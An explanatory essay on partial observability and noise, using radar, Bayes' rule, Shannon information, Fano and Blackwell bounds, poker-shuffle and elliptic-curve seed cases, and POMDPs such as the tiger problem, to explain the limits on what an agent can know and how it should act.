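# Partial observability and noise: the limits on what any agent can know

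## What does it mean to see only part of the world?

Partial observability means that an agent must act without access to everything its decision depends on. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Card players face this problem because the other hands are hidden and thinking harder won't reveal them, whereas chess players can see the whole position and lack only foresight. Most practical decisions are more like cards than chess. Control engineers, statisticians, communication theorists and economists have all studied the problem, largely separately, but a small shared vocabulary covers most of what they found.

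An officer watching a ship's radar in fog faces all the main forms of this problem. The National Academies' *Wind Turbine Generator Impacts to Marine Vessel Radar* (2022) explains that a rotating antenna sends out several thousand short radio pulses a second, and that hulls, rocks and waves reflect a little of each pulse back. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. One full turn produces a map of echoes, but the officer wants to know where the boats are.

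### Six limits on one screen

If a fishing boat lies behind a headland, the rock blocks the radar pulses, and the screen looks the same as it would without the boat. This is occlusion, in which part of the situation has no effect on the present observation. According to *Radar Navigation*, a chapter of a US government manual for mariners, these shadows cause more confusion than any other distortion of the radar picture, and a cove that shows up from one position can vanish from another nearby. Control theorists developed the first general mathematics for hidden conditions around 1960, and that work led to the partially observable decision process, a model of how to act when part of the situation is hidden.

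Noise is random variation in the observation that the boats do not cause. Waves and rain also return echoes, which mariners call clutter. The officer can turn down the gain so that weak echoes no longer appear, but this removes faint boats along with the clutter. Comparing several turns of the antenna works better, because a real target stays roughly where it is while clutter jumps about. Astronomers developed the first theory of random measurement error about two centuries ago, and radar engineers later added signal detection theory, which describes how well any observer can tell a signal from noise.

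Two boats close together may appear on radar as a single blip, because every sensor has a limited resolution, the smallest difference it can register. If the boats lie on the same bearing less than half a pulse length apart, their echoes overlap. For a pulse of one microsecond, that distance is 150 metres. The width of the beam limits how well the radar can separate boats that are side by side. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, sets a minimum standard in *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*. In calm water and at short range, a radar should show two targets separately if they are 40 metres apart in distance or 2.5 degrees apart in bearing. An angle of 2.5 degrees spans about 80 metres at one nautical mile and 400 metres at five, so boats merge more easily the farther away they are. Long before radar, in the 1870s,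 Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a microscope can separate.

A harbour office counts passing vessels by the day. A total of 48 could mean one boat every half hour, or an empty sea until dusk and then the whole fishing fleet at once. The obstacle is scale, meaning how finely someone samples or sums what they observe. The office lost the hourly detail when it added up the counts, not because a sensor failed. Statisticians encountered this problem in the 1930s, when they found that correlations between census figures changed with the size of the districts they compared.

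Latency is the time between an event and the moment the agent can act on news of it. A radar echo takes only about a ten-thousandth of a second to cover ten miles out and back, but the antenna needs a few seconds for each turn, so some part of the picture is always that old. IMO allows a tracking computer up to one minute to show the trend of a target's motion and three to predict it. According to *Radar Navigation*, an officer may need five minutes or more to take bearings, plot them on a paper chart and order a turn. In five minutes, a ship making 12 knots covers a nautical mile. Control engineers were the first to work out the harm delay can do, since a regulator that corrects too late can enlarge the swings it is meant to damp.

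The captain of the other ship knows whether it is about to turn, but the officer does not. The radar's forecast doesn't help, because it only extends the ship's past motion in a straight line. Economists first developed a theory of this kind of asymmetry, where one party to a transaction observes something another does not, in the 1960s and 1970s, under the name information economics. Seafarers can partly remedy the problem. Under the international collision rules, a change of course to avoid another vessel should, where circumstances allow, be large enough for that vessel to notice by eye or by radar, which makes the captain's intention visible.

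### From state to belief

The state is the full condition of the part of the world that matters to the decision. For the officer, it is the position, speed and intended course of every nearby vessel. The observation is what reaches the agent, here the pattern of echoes. It depends on the state but may not be enough to identify it.

An observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) let this function depend on the agent's action as well. This suits the radar example, because steering round the headland changes what the screen shows for the same boat. The function can also describe the radar's two limits, occlusion and noise. Under occlusion, if two states differ only in the hidden boat, any given observation is as likely in one as in the other. Noise means that a single state can produce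 many different screens, each with some probability.

The agent maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over states given everything it has observed so far. When a new observation arrives, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its prior, the belief it held before the observation, to a new belief.

Suppose a radar sounds an alarm whenever an echo passes a certain strength, and a boat is present in some patch of water 1% of the time. The alarm sounds 90% of the time when a boat is there and 5% of the time when none is. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a boat is only about 15%, even though the radar detects 90% of boats. In 10,000 such moments, a boat is present in about 100 and triggers about 90 alarms, while the 9,900 moments without a boat produce about 495 false alarms.

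| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No boat | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of 585 alarms, 90 come from boats, which is about 15%. In symbols:

P(boat | alarm) = P(alarm | boat) × P(boat) / P(alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The vertical bar means "given". The alarm raises the probability fifteenfold, but a boat is still unlikely, because the water is empty so often that false alarms, though rare, outnumber true ones. If the alarm stays silent, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

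Improving the catch rate hardly helps. If the alarm never missed a boat, the chance that an alarm meant a real boat would rise only to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 27%. Real radar sets do far better than this invented one, at least in clear conditions. IMO bases its required detection ranges on a target appearing in 8 scans out of 10 and a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000. At those rates, with the same 1% prior, an alarm has about a 99% chance of being a real boat.

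If the next sweep also raises an alarm, the prior is now 15%, and the same arithmetic gives 77%. This assumes that the two alarms err independently, which is roughly true if breaking waves cause the false alarms. If an uncharted rock caused the first false alarm, it will cause the second too, so the second alarm adds little evidence.

### How much an observation is worth

The usual measure of uncertainty comes from the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of a set of possibilities as

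H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy, measured in bits, is the negative of the sum of each possibility's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit before anyone sees the result. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room and calls out the results over a bad telephone line, so that the listener mishears one call in a hundred. Each call conveys less than 0.99 bits, because the listener doesn't know which calls were misheard. Shannon measured the information conveyed by subtracting the uncertainty that remains after the message arrives from the uncertainty before it, which is one bit for a fair coin. A listener who hears "heads" is 99% sure of heads, and the entropy of a 99-to-1 split is 0.081 bits, so each call conveys 0.919 bits. If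 the listener mishears half the calls, the remaining uncertainty is one full bit. The line then conveys nothing, even though half the answers are still right, because the listener could do as well by guessing.

The quantity Shannon computed is now called mutual information. It is the average number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the state. It equals H(state) − H(state | observation), where the second term is the remaining entropy averaged over all possible observations.

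Shannon proved that an observation never increases uncertainty on average, but a single observation can. Before any alarm, the odds are 99 to 1 against a boat, and the officer's uncertainty is 0.081 bits. After an alarm, the odds are roughly 85 to 15 against, and the uncertainty rises to 0.62 bits. Silence is much more common than an alarm, and it makes the officer slightly more certain that the water is empty. Averaged over alarms and silences, uncertainty falls by 0.033 bits, which is the mutual information.

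Bits measure uncertainty but not how much is at stake. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A bit about the colour of a distant ship's hull is therefore the same amount of information as a bit about whether that ship will hit the observer's.

### Noise and bias

Errors can be biased or noisy. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots are biased because they land close together but systematically off target, and anyone could predict where the next one will go. Shots that scatter all around the bull's-eye are noisy, and knowing where the last one landed doesn't help predict the next.

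A radar picture contains both random and systematic errors. Clutter produces scattered errors. The gyrocompass, which supplies the direction of north, may be wrong by a degree or more, and this shifts every bearing by the same amount in the same direction. At ten nautical miles, one degree displaces a target by about 320 metres. Checking against a visual bearing does not reveal the problem, because that bearing contains the same gyrocompass error.

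For repeated measurements of a fixed quantity, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is the average squared scatter around the mean reading. Suppose a ship's gyrocompass has a constant error of 1 degree and its bearings have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A single bearing then has an average squared error of 1 + 4 = 5, and the mean of 16 independent bearings has one of 1 + 4/16 = 1.25. Averaging more bearings reduces the variance, but the total stays above 1 because the bias remains. To remove the bias, the ship's officer needs another kind of observation, such as a bearing on a lighthouse from an exactly known position, which reveals the offset so that it can be subtracted.

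Shannon also distinguished noise from distortion. Distortion changes a given signal in the same way every time, and the receiver can undo it as long as no two signals come out alike. A constant gyro error can be undone this way. But if two boats merge into one blip, and a single larger vessel would have produced the same blip, the receiver can't tell which was there, even if nothing in the system is random.

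### Three ways to be wrong

An agent can reach a false conclusion because it lacks an observation, has not done a computation, or has a false model. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one led to the error.

The officer can't observe the boat behind the headland, so a faster computer won't change the officer's belief about it, but a new position or a radio call can. Such remedies have drawbacks. According to the National Academies, an antenna 20 feet above the water can detect a target at the surface out to about 5.5 nautical miles. Mounting it higher extends that range but also increases clutter from the sea and makes objects close to the ship harder to detect.

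In other cases an agent already has all the information it needs but hasn't worked out what it implies. Successive echoes on a radar screen may imply that two ships will collide in twelve minutes, but nobody will know this unless someone plots them. The collision rules therefore require plotting, or some equally systematic observation, from any vessel with a working radar. Shannon gave the pure case, a machine that prints the digits of π. Its output holds no information in his sense, because a second machine could compute the same digits at the receiving end without any message, though he added that this might be impractical.

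False models are harder to notice because the observation can be accurate and the arithmetic correct. *Radar Navigation* describes an overhead power cable in the Straits of Messina that returns the same echo as a ship on a steady bearing at a shrinking distance, the classic sign of a coming collision. When the officer alters course, the echo stays on its steady bearing. The radar is working properly, but the officer didn't include cables among the things that could produce such an echo.

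A model can also include the right possibilities but assign them the wrong probabilities. If rough weather raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% and the officer still assumes 5%, the officer will calculate a 15% chance of a boat after an alarm when the true chance is about 4%. Badings and colleagues point out that the best course of action is often highly sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the probabilities are right, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Measuring the alarm's error rate in heavy seas, for example, reduces epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only in the sense that nobody can realistically gather the knowledge that would remove it, and Badings and colleagues concede that what counts as realistic may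 be a matter of philosophical debate.

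## Is the information missing, or only hard to extract?

When an agent can't work out the state, its observations may not contain the necessary information, or nobody may have found a computation that extracts it. The two cases look the same because people try and fail in both. A few theorems help to tell them apart, and these hold for every method of analysis, including those not yet invented.

### Why processing can't add information

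Suppose an agent makes an observation O and computes a result R from it. The computation may be a simple average or a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. It may also involve random choices, as long as they have no connection with the state. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(state; R) ≤ I(state; O)

Here I stands for mutual information. On average, R reduces uncertainty about the state by no more than O does.

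The proof uses only Shannon's result that an observation never increases uncertainty on average. Someone who has both O and R is exactly as uncertain about the state as someone who has only O, because R came from O alone. Losing O can't reduce uncertainty on average, so someone who has only R is at least as uncertain as someone who has both. In symbols, H(state | R) ≥ H(state | O, R) = H(state | O), and subtracting both ends from H(state) gives the inequality.

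Processing often loses information. A radar alarm that reports only whether an echo passed a threshold discards its strength, so the officer can't distinguish a borderline echo from a huge one. No information about the state is lost if someone could reconstruct O from R, or if the discarded part had no bearing on the state. Computation can still be very useful. For example, plotting the echoes can reveal a coming collision.

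### When one source is better than another

The data processing inequality compares an observation with a processed version of itself. The statistician David Blackwell compared any two sources of information. In papers of 1951 and 1953, he worked out when source A is at least as good as source B for every decision, whatever the prior, the available actions and the stakes. This happens exactly when B is a garbled copy of A, meaning that someone with A's report could scramble it, without knowing the state, into a report that has the same probabilities as B's. In symbols, there must be scrambling probabilities G(b | a), the same in every state, such that

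P(b | state) = Σₐ G(b | a) P(a | state)

The easy half of the theorem is that if B is a garbled copy of A, A can't be worse, because anyone who has A can generate a B report and do whatever the owner of B would have done. The harder half is that if B is not a garbled copy of A, B does better for at least one decision.

In many pairs of sources, neither is better overall. For example, the radar alarm catches 90% of boats and sounds falsely 5% of the time, while a stricter alarm catches 70% and sounds falsely 1% of the time. Neither is a garbled copy of the other. The table compares them over 10,000 moments, with a boat present in 100 of them, and measures losses in units of one false alarm.

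| | Missed boats | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm | 10 | 495 | 595 | 1,495 |
| Strict alarm | 30 | 99 | 399 | 3,099 |

The strict alarm conveys slightly more information (0.035 bits against 0.033), but it is a much worse choice when missing a boat would do great harm. So we can't decide which sensor to buy by counting bits alone. Robotics has an ordering much like Blackwell's, in which one sensor ranks above another if the first can simulate the second. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) points out that this ordering leaves most pairs of sensors unranked.

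### How many errors must remain

The information theorist Robert Fano found a link between missing bits and unavoidable mistakes. Suppose there are N possible states and an observer's best guess is wrong with probability e. A helper who knows the truth could pass it on in two stages. Telling the observer whether the guess was right takes at most h(e) bits on average, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess was wrong, naming the true state among the other N − 1 takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Together these must cover all the uncertainty the observer had left, which gives Fano's inequality:

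H(state | observation) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

Since h(e) is never more than one bit, it follows that

e ≥ (H(state | observation) − 1) / log₂ N

Suppose a secret key is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, or 10 bits of uncertainty, and a spy learns 5 bits about it. With 5 bits still unknown, the spy will guess the key wrong at least (5 − 1)/10, or 40%, of the time. If the spy learned the 5 bits by reading five of the key's ten binary digits, 32 keys are still possible, and even the best guess is wrong 31 times in 32, or about 97% of the time.

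The bound is so far off here because it must hold for every observation that conveys 5 bits. An informer who reveals the whole key half the time and otherwise stays silent also conveys 5 bits on average, and the spy's error rate is then about 50%. Another informer always names a key, giving the right one about 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. This also conveys 5 bits but leaves an error rate of about 40%, so no general bound could be tighter. Fano's inequality can prove that an observation is too poor for a task, but not that it is good enough.

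### A ceiling on a robot's reward

Majumdar and colleagues turned a bound of this type into a limit on how well a robot can perform with a given sensor. They measure success by a reward between 0 and 1. Let q be the best average reward that a robot can earn while ignoring its sensor, and let I be the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the state. For a single decision, no software can earn more than the largest p that satisfies

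p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left-hand side measures, in bits, how different a coin with probability p is from a coin with probability q. If a robot can earn 0.5 blind and its sensor provides 0.1 bits, it can earn at most about 0.68 with the sensor. The limit depends on the task as well as the sensor, because a sensor can add little when the robot can already earn 0.95 blind. For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound repeatedly, working backwards from the last step.

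In one of their examples, a robot moves along a row of five squares. From left to right, these are two ordinary squares, the goal, another ordinary square, and lava. The robot starts at random on any square except the lava and has five time steps. Each step earns 1 at the goal, 0.1 on an ordinary square, and nothing on the lava. Once the robot reaches the goal or the lava, it stays there. The moves left, right, right lead to the goal from every starting square, because a robot that tries to move left from the leftmost square stays where it is. This plan needs no sensor and earns 3.425 on average. When the sensor reports a square at random, the method gives an upper limit of 3.5 on the average reward, so this plan is within 0.075 of the best possible. A robot that always knew its position would average 4.1.

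A computer can also find the best possible policy exactly for a problem this small. That took about 20 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the bound, and exact planning soon becomes impractical as problems grow.

In a more realistic simulation, a robot chose one of ten paths past six randomly placed pillars, using a sensor that measures distance along a set of rays. Majumdar and colleagues estimated by sampling, with 95% confidence, that a robot with 5 rays could have at most a 0.79 chance of avoiding a collision. A neural network using 50 rays achieved about 0.86. Better software therefore can't raise the 5-ray robot's chance to the level already reached with 50 rays.

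These ceilings assume that the engineers have described the sensor's errors correctly. Even if they have, a ceiling may be higher than any software can reach, so a robot that performs well below it doesn't necessarily have poor software. Majumdar and colleagues open their paper with the dispute over whether self-driving cars can manage with cameras alone, but their examples are far too simple to settle it.

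### Data that held more than people saw

Computation can't reveal the other players' hands at a real card table, but in the late 1990s it could reveal them online. *How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker* (Datamation, 1999) describes how Arkin, Hill and colleagues broke the shuffling program behind a popular site. The company had published the program to show that its games were fair.

A pack of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. But the program generated each shuffle by fixed arithmetic from a single 32-bit number, the seed, so it could produce at most 2³² orders, or about 4 billion. It set the seed to the number of milliseconds since midnight by its clock, which reduced the possibilities to 86.4 million. Arkin and colleagues cut these to about 200,000 by synchronising their clock with the site's.

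A player then needed to know only five cards, the two in hand and the first three that the dealer turned face up. Five cards can appear in about 312 million sequences, so there is less than one chance in a thousand that even one wrong deck among the 200,000 candidates would match all five. A home computer could search the candidates during play and display everyone's cards. After a truly random shuffle, the same five cards would leave about 2¹⁹⁷ possible orders. The other players' cards were just as revealing, but those players didn't know how the program worked and had not done the search.

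A similar generator explains a puzzle in cryptography that went unsolved until October 2026. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign and protect data. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the 160-bit seeds that determine these curves without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to plant a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find the sentence. A team at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, then discovered that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

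Valsorda (2026) rebuilt the procedure and confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed of the curve P-256, for example, was the 1,842nd output of the generator after it was started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so an ordinary computer could have tried every one as a start time. People had instead searched through sentences because they had the wrong model of how the seeds were made.

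The discovery also limits what the NSA could have done. If it had chosen freely among the seconds of 1997 and 1998, and among the first 16 suitable seeds for each second, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, while the known proposal for planting a weakness needed 70. Valsorda still can't explain why about half of the seeds that meet the known criteria never appeared in the standard.

Researchers in medical imaging have shown that information is present in images without finding out where it lies. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists widely believed nobody could do. The researchers treated race as a social category, not a biological one. They measured the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group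 than to a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99, even on images from datasets they had not trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. One ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. Some signal remained even when they shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers could not identify any feature that explained the result.

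By the data processing inequality, a network can't get more information about a new patient from an X-ray than the X-ray contains. The high scores therefore prove that the X-rays contained the information, whatever its source. A poor score would be much weaker evidence that the information was missing. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound but did worse on race. The race predictions did not transfer well between institutions and seemed to rely on known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between the groups. Ultrasound may contain less information about race than X-rays do, or these networks may have missed it. More recently, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

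### Information for observers with limited computing

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with an enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to motivate a measure that depends on the observer's computational limits.

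They begin with a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule turns an observation X into probabilities for an unknown Y. The penalty for a rule is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest penalty that any rule in V achieves, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without seeing X. The V-information is the difference:

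I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals the ordinary mutual information.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and Y is whether they match. Seeing both coins provides one bit of mutual information about Y. But if each of the observer's prediction rules can use only one coin, the V-information is zero, because one coin alone doesn't help predict whether the two match. If a helper compares the coins and writes the result on a card for the observer, the V-information rises to one bit.

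Xu and colleagues describe such gains as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes them better, as processing that makes existing information more usable without creating any. The helper, for example, knew only what the coins showed.

This measure divides a limited observer's remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), into two parts. H(Y | X) is the part due to information missing from the observation, and H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X) is the part that better computation could remove. People can usually estimate only the total, because they can test the prediction rules they have but rarely know how well the best possible rule would do.

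V-information concerns a particular unknown, such as an enemy's plans. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask how much pattern an observer can find in a dataset as a whole. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit, and pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits it takes to specify the data with the program's help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random.

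A secure random number generator, unlike the one at the poker site, stretches a secret seed of k bits into a string of n bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's ordinary entropy is only k bits, however long it is. Finzi and colleagues proved that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits and its epiplexity is close to constant. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore predict almost all of a long string, while any realistic observer would see almost pure noise. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which is widely believed but unproved.

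Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. The starting row determines the final row, so no information is missing. With one rule, known as rule 15, the models soon predicted the results perfectly. With rule 54, they improved slowly with more computing. With rule 30, they made no progress. Someone who saw only the failure on rule 30 might easily conclude that the final rows were random.

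Both measures depend on assumptions about the observer. V-information changes with the set of rules V, and in practice Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, not by searching through all programs. High epiplexity doesn't mean that the structure is useful for any particular task.

### Can a good model add information?

An experienced radar officer can recognise a fishing boat from an echo that means nothing to a novice. A good model therefore seems to add information to the observation. It does, but the information comes from the officer's experience or the model's training data, which are observations too. If D stands for the training data, the data processing inequality becomes

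I(state; R) ≤ I(state; O, D)

and the right-hand side can be larger than I(state; O).

Where boats are present 1% of the time, the sensitive alarm implies only a 15% chance of a boat. If harbour records show that boats are there 10% of the time at dusk, the same alarm at dusk implies a 67% chance. The improvement comes entirely from the records. Programs that fill in detail in blurred photographs draw on other photographs in the same way. But the records describe a typical evening, so if the fleet stayed in port tonight, relying on them will make the officer more confident in a false alarm.

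Finzi and colleagues raise the harder case of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess without learning from human games. It had only the rules and a learning procedure, both short, so training data can't explain its skill. But chess has no hidden state to discover. The rules already determine which moves are good, and AlphaZero used thousands of hours of computing to find them. The same amount of computing would not reveal a card that an honest dealer has placed face down.

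### Three questions to ask of any limit

1. Do two states that call for different decisions give the same observations? If every possible observation is equally probable in both, no amount of data or computing will separate them. An officer who can't see behind the headland is in this position. A single identical reading is not enough to establish it, since two states can produce the same screen today and different ones tomorrow.

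2. If the observations differ, how much data and computing would it take to separate the states? Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time takes about 270 tosses, if the observer accepts a 5% risk of error either way. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 27,000. The computing can range from a few seconds, as with the poker site, to more than anyone could ever carry out, as with a secure generator.

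3. Could an action or another sensor separate them? The officer can steer round the headland, and an engineer can fit 50 rays in place of 5. The best use of an extra sensor never makes decisions worse on average, apart from what it costs, because the agent is free to ignore it. The missing observation may also be very small compared with what it makes possible, as when a 50-bit password opens an archive of a million files.

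## How should an agent act on what it cannot see?

A ship's officer who can't see behind a headland still has to choose a course. The ship can save time by keeping close to the rocks, or swing wide so the officer can see what is there. The standard tool for comparing such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it into artificial intelligence from operations research.

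### The parts of a POMDP

A POMDP has six parts:

- the possible states
- the possible actions
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- the possible observations
- an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent starts with a belief about the state. It aims to earn as much reward as possible on average, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

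After each action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b in two steps. It first predicts where the action has probably taken the world:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule, where the sum in the denominator runs over every state x:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(o | x, a) b̄(x)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start on any of those three, and it tries to move east. It succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west, and a wall at either end keeps it in the row.

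| Probability of being in | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After predicting the move | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east without seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The robot has seen the same blank square twice, yet it is now 74% sure of its position, because it would probably have reached the goal already if it had started further west.

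The prediction step is easy to leave out. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) admit in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their program skipped it, which gives wrong beliefs whenever an action can change the state.

### Why the belief can replace the history

Suppose two officers have watched different radar pictures for an hour but now hold the same belief about the boats around them. The past can affect what happens next only through the present state, and the officers agree on how probable each possible present state is. They therefore make the same predictions for any course, and the same course is best for both. Neither would gain anything by looking back through the hour's pictures.

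Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits the idea of planning with beliefs to Stratonovich, Dynkin and Åström, who published it between 1960 and 1965. Planning with beliefs turns a problem with hidden states into one with a fully visible state, because the agent always knows its own belief.

The argument depends on the agent's model being correct. If the officer has the wrong false-alarm rate for rough weather, the old pictures are still useful, because a long run of false alarms would reveal the mistake. An agent that is unsure of its model can treat the unknown rate as another hidden part of the state, though this makes its belief larger.

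### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues devised a small example that is now standard. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random.

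If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

Before any noise, p is 0.5 and opening either door has an expected reward of −45. One noise from the left raises p to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Noises from opposite sides cancel out, so p depends only on how many more noises have come from the left than from the right.

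| Lead of left over right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Listening doesn't move the tiger or earn any reward, so it is useful only if it leads to a better choice later. The first noise isn't enough by itself, because opening a door after hearing it is still worse than listening again. An agent that evaluated each observation separately, asking only whether the next one would change its decision, would have no reason to start listening.

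The best plan depends on how much time is left. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure, because otherwise the expected reward is lower than the −1 for listening. With two moves left, it should always listen first, because opening a door resets the game and the best final move would then be to listen. When the game continues indefinitely with discounted rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes about 2.7 noises on average and yields a net reward of about 4 per game, including the −1 for each time it listens.

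Waiting for a lead of three would earn more per game, about 5.2, and would be the better rule for an agent that plays only once. In the repeated game, the extra listening delays the next treasure and lowers average earnings per move from 1.08 to 0.98. So how sure an agent should be before it acts depends on what else it could do with the time.

If hearing is only 65% accurate, the agent needs to hear five more noises from one side than the other before it opens a door, which takes about 15 noises on average. The total penalty for listening is then larger than the expected reward from opening a door. The agent continues only because the rules don't let it quit, and listening forever would be even worse.

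In 1973 Smallwood and Sondik described how the best achievable value changes with the agent's belief. The value of a fixed plan is the average of its values in each state, weighted by the belief, so with two states it plots as a straight line. The agent can choose the best plan for its belief, so the best value follows the upper edge of these lines. With one move left in the tiger problem, that edge is flat at −1 for beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9 and rises to 10 at 0 and 1. An agent with no idea where the tiger is would therefore gain 11 by learning its location for certain.

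Outside games, few actions serve only to gather information. Spaan gives the example of a bridge whose cracks only an inspection can reveal, and inspectors have to close the bridge to do it. A robot that drives into a dead end learns where it is from the crash. A POMDP needs no separate category for actions that provide information, because the value of every action depends on its reward, its effect on the state and the information it provides.

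### When two places look alike

An agent that responds only to its latest observation must act the same way in states that look the same. Spaan describes a case with two identical-looking states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives a reward of −1 and leaves it where it is. The action that gives 1 in one state gives −1 in the other. The totals below assume a discount factor of 0.9.

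| Agent | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Always takes the same action | −8 at best |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Remembers its last action and alternates | 8 at worst |

Choosing at random works better than any fixed response because it at least gets the agent out of the state where it is stuck. But an agent that remembers one past action can recover most of the performance it lost because the state was hidden.

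Memory also helps an agent work out where it is. Spaan's second example is a robot in a circular corridor with three identical doors at uneven distances. When it first senses a door, its belief splits among the three. It then moves about four places and senses a door again. Only one pair of doors is that far apart, so the robot can place itself fairly well. After a further move it senses bare wall, which is common, and it becomes less certain of its position again.

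Once somebody has found the plan, the agent sometimes doesn't need to calculate beliefs. In the tiger problem, it only has to track how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Kaelbling and colleagues show how to extract such a compact plan automatically, but nobody knows a limit on how large the plan may be for a problem of a given size.

### Observability in control theory

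Control engineers call a system observable if a series of readings can reveal its whole state, even when no single reading does. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term around 1960.

Suppose a ship moves in a straight line at a constant velocity. Its state consists of its position and its velocity. One position reading says nothing about velocity, but two readings taken a time Δt apart give it:

v = (p₂ − p₁) / Δt

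Suppose the ship's instruments measure only velocity. The navigator can work out how far the ship has travelled but not where it started, because a ship that began a mile further north would produce exactly the same readings. More velocity readings or more computing would not help, but a single sighting of a known lighthouse would let the navigator work out the starting point.

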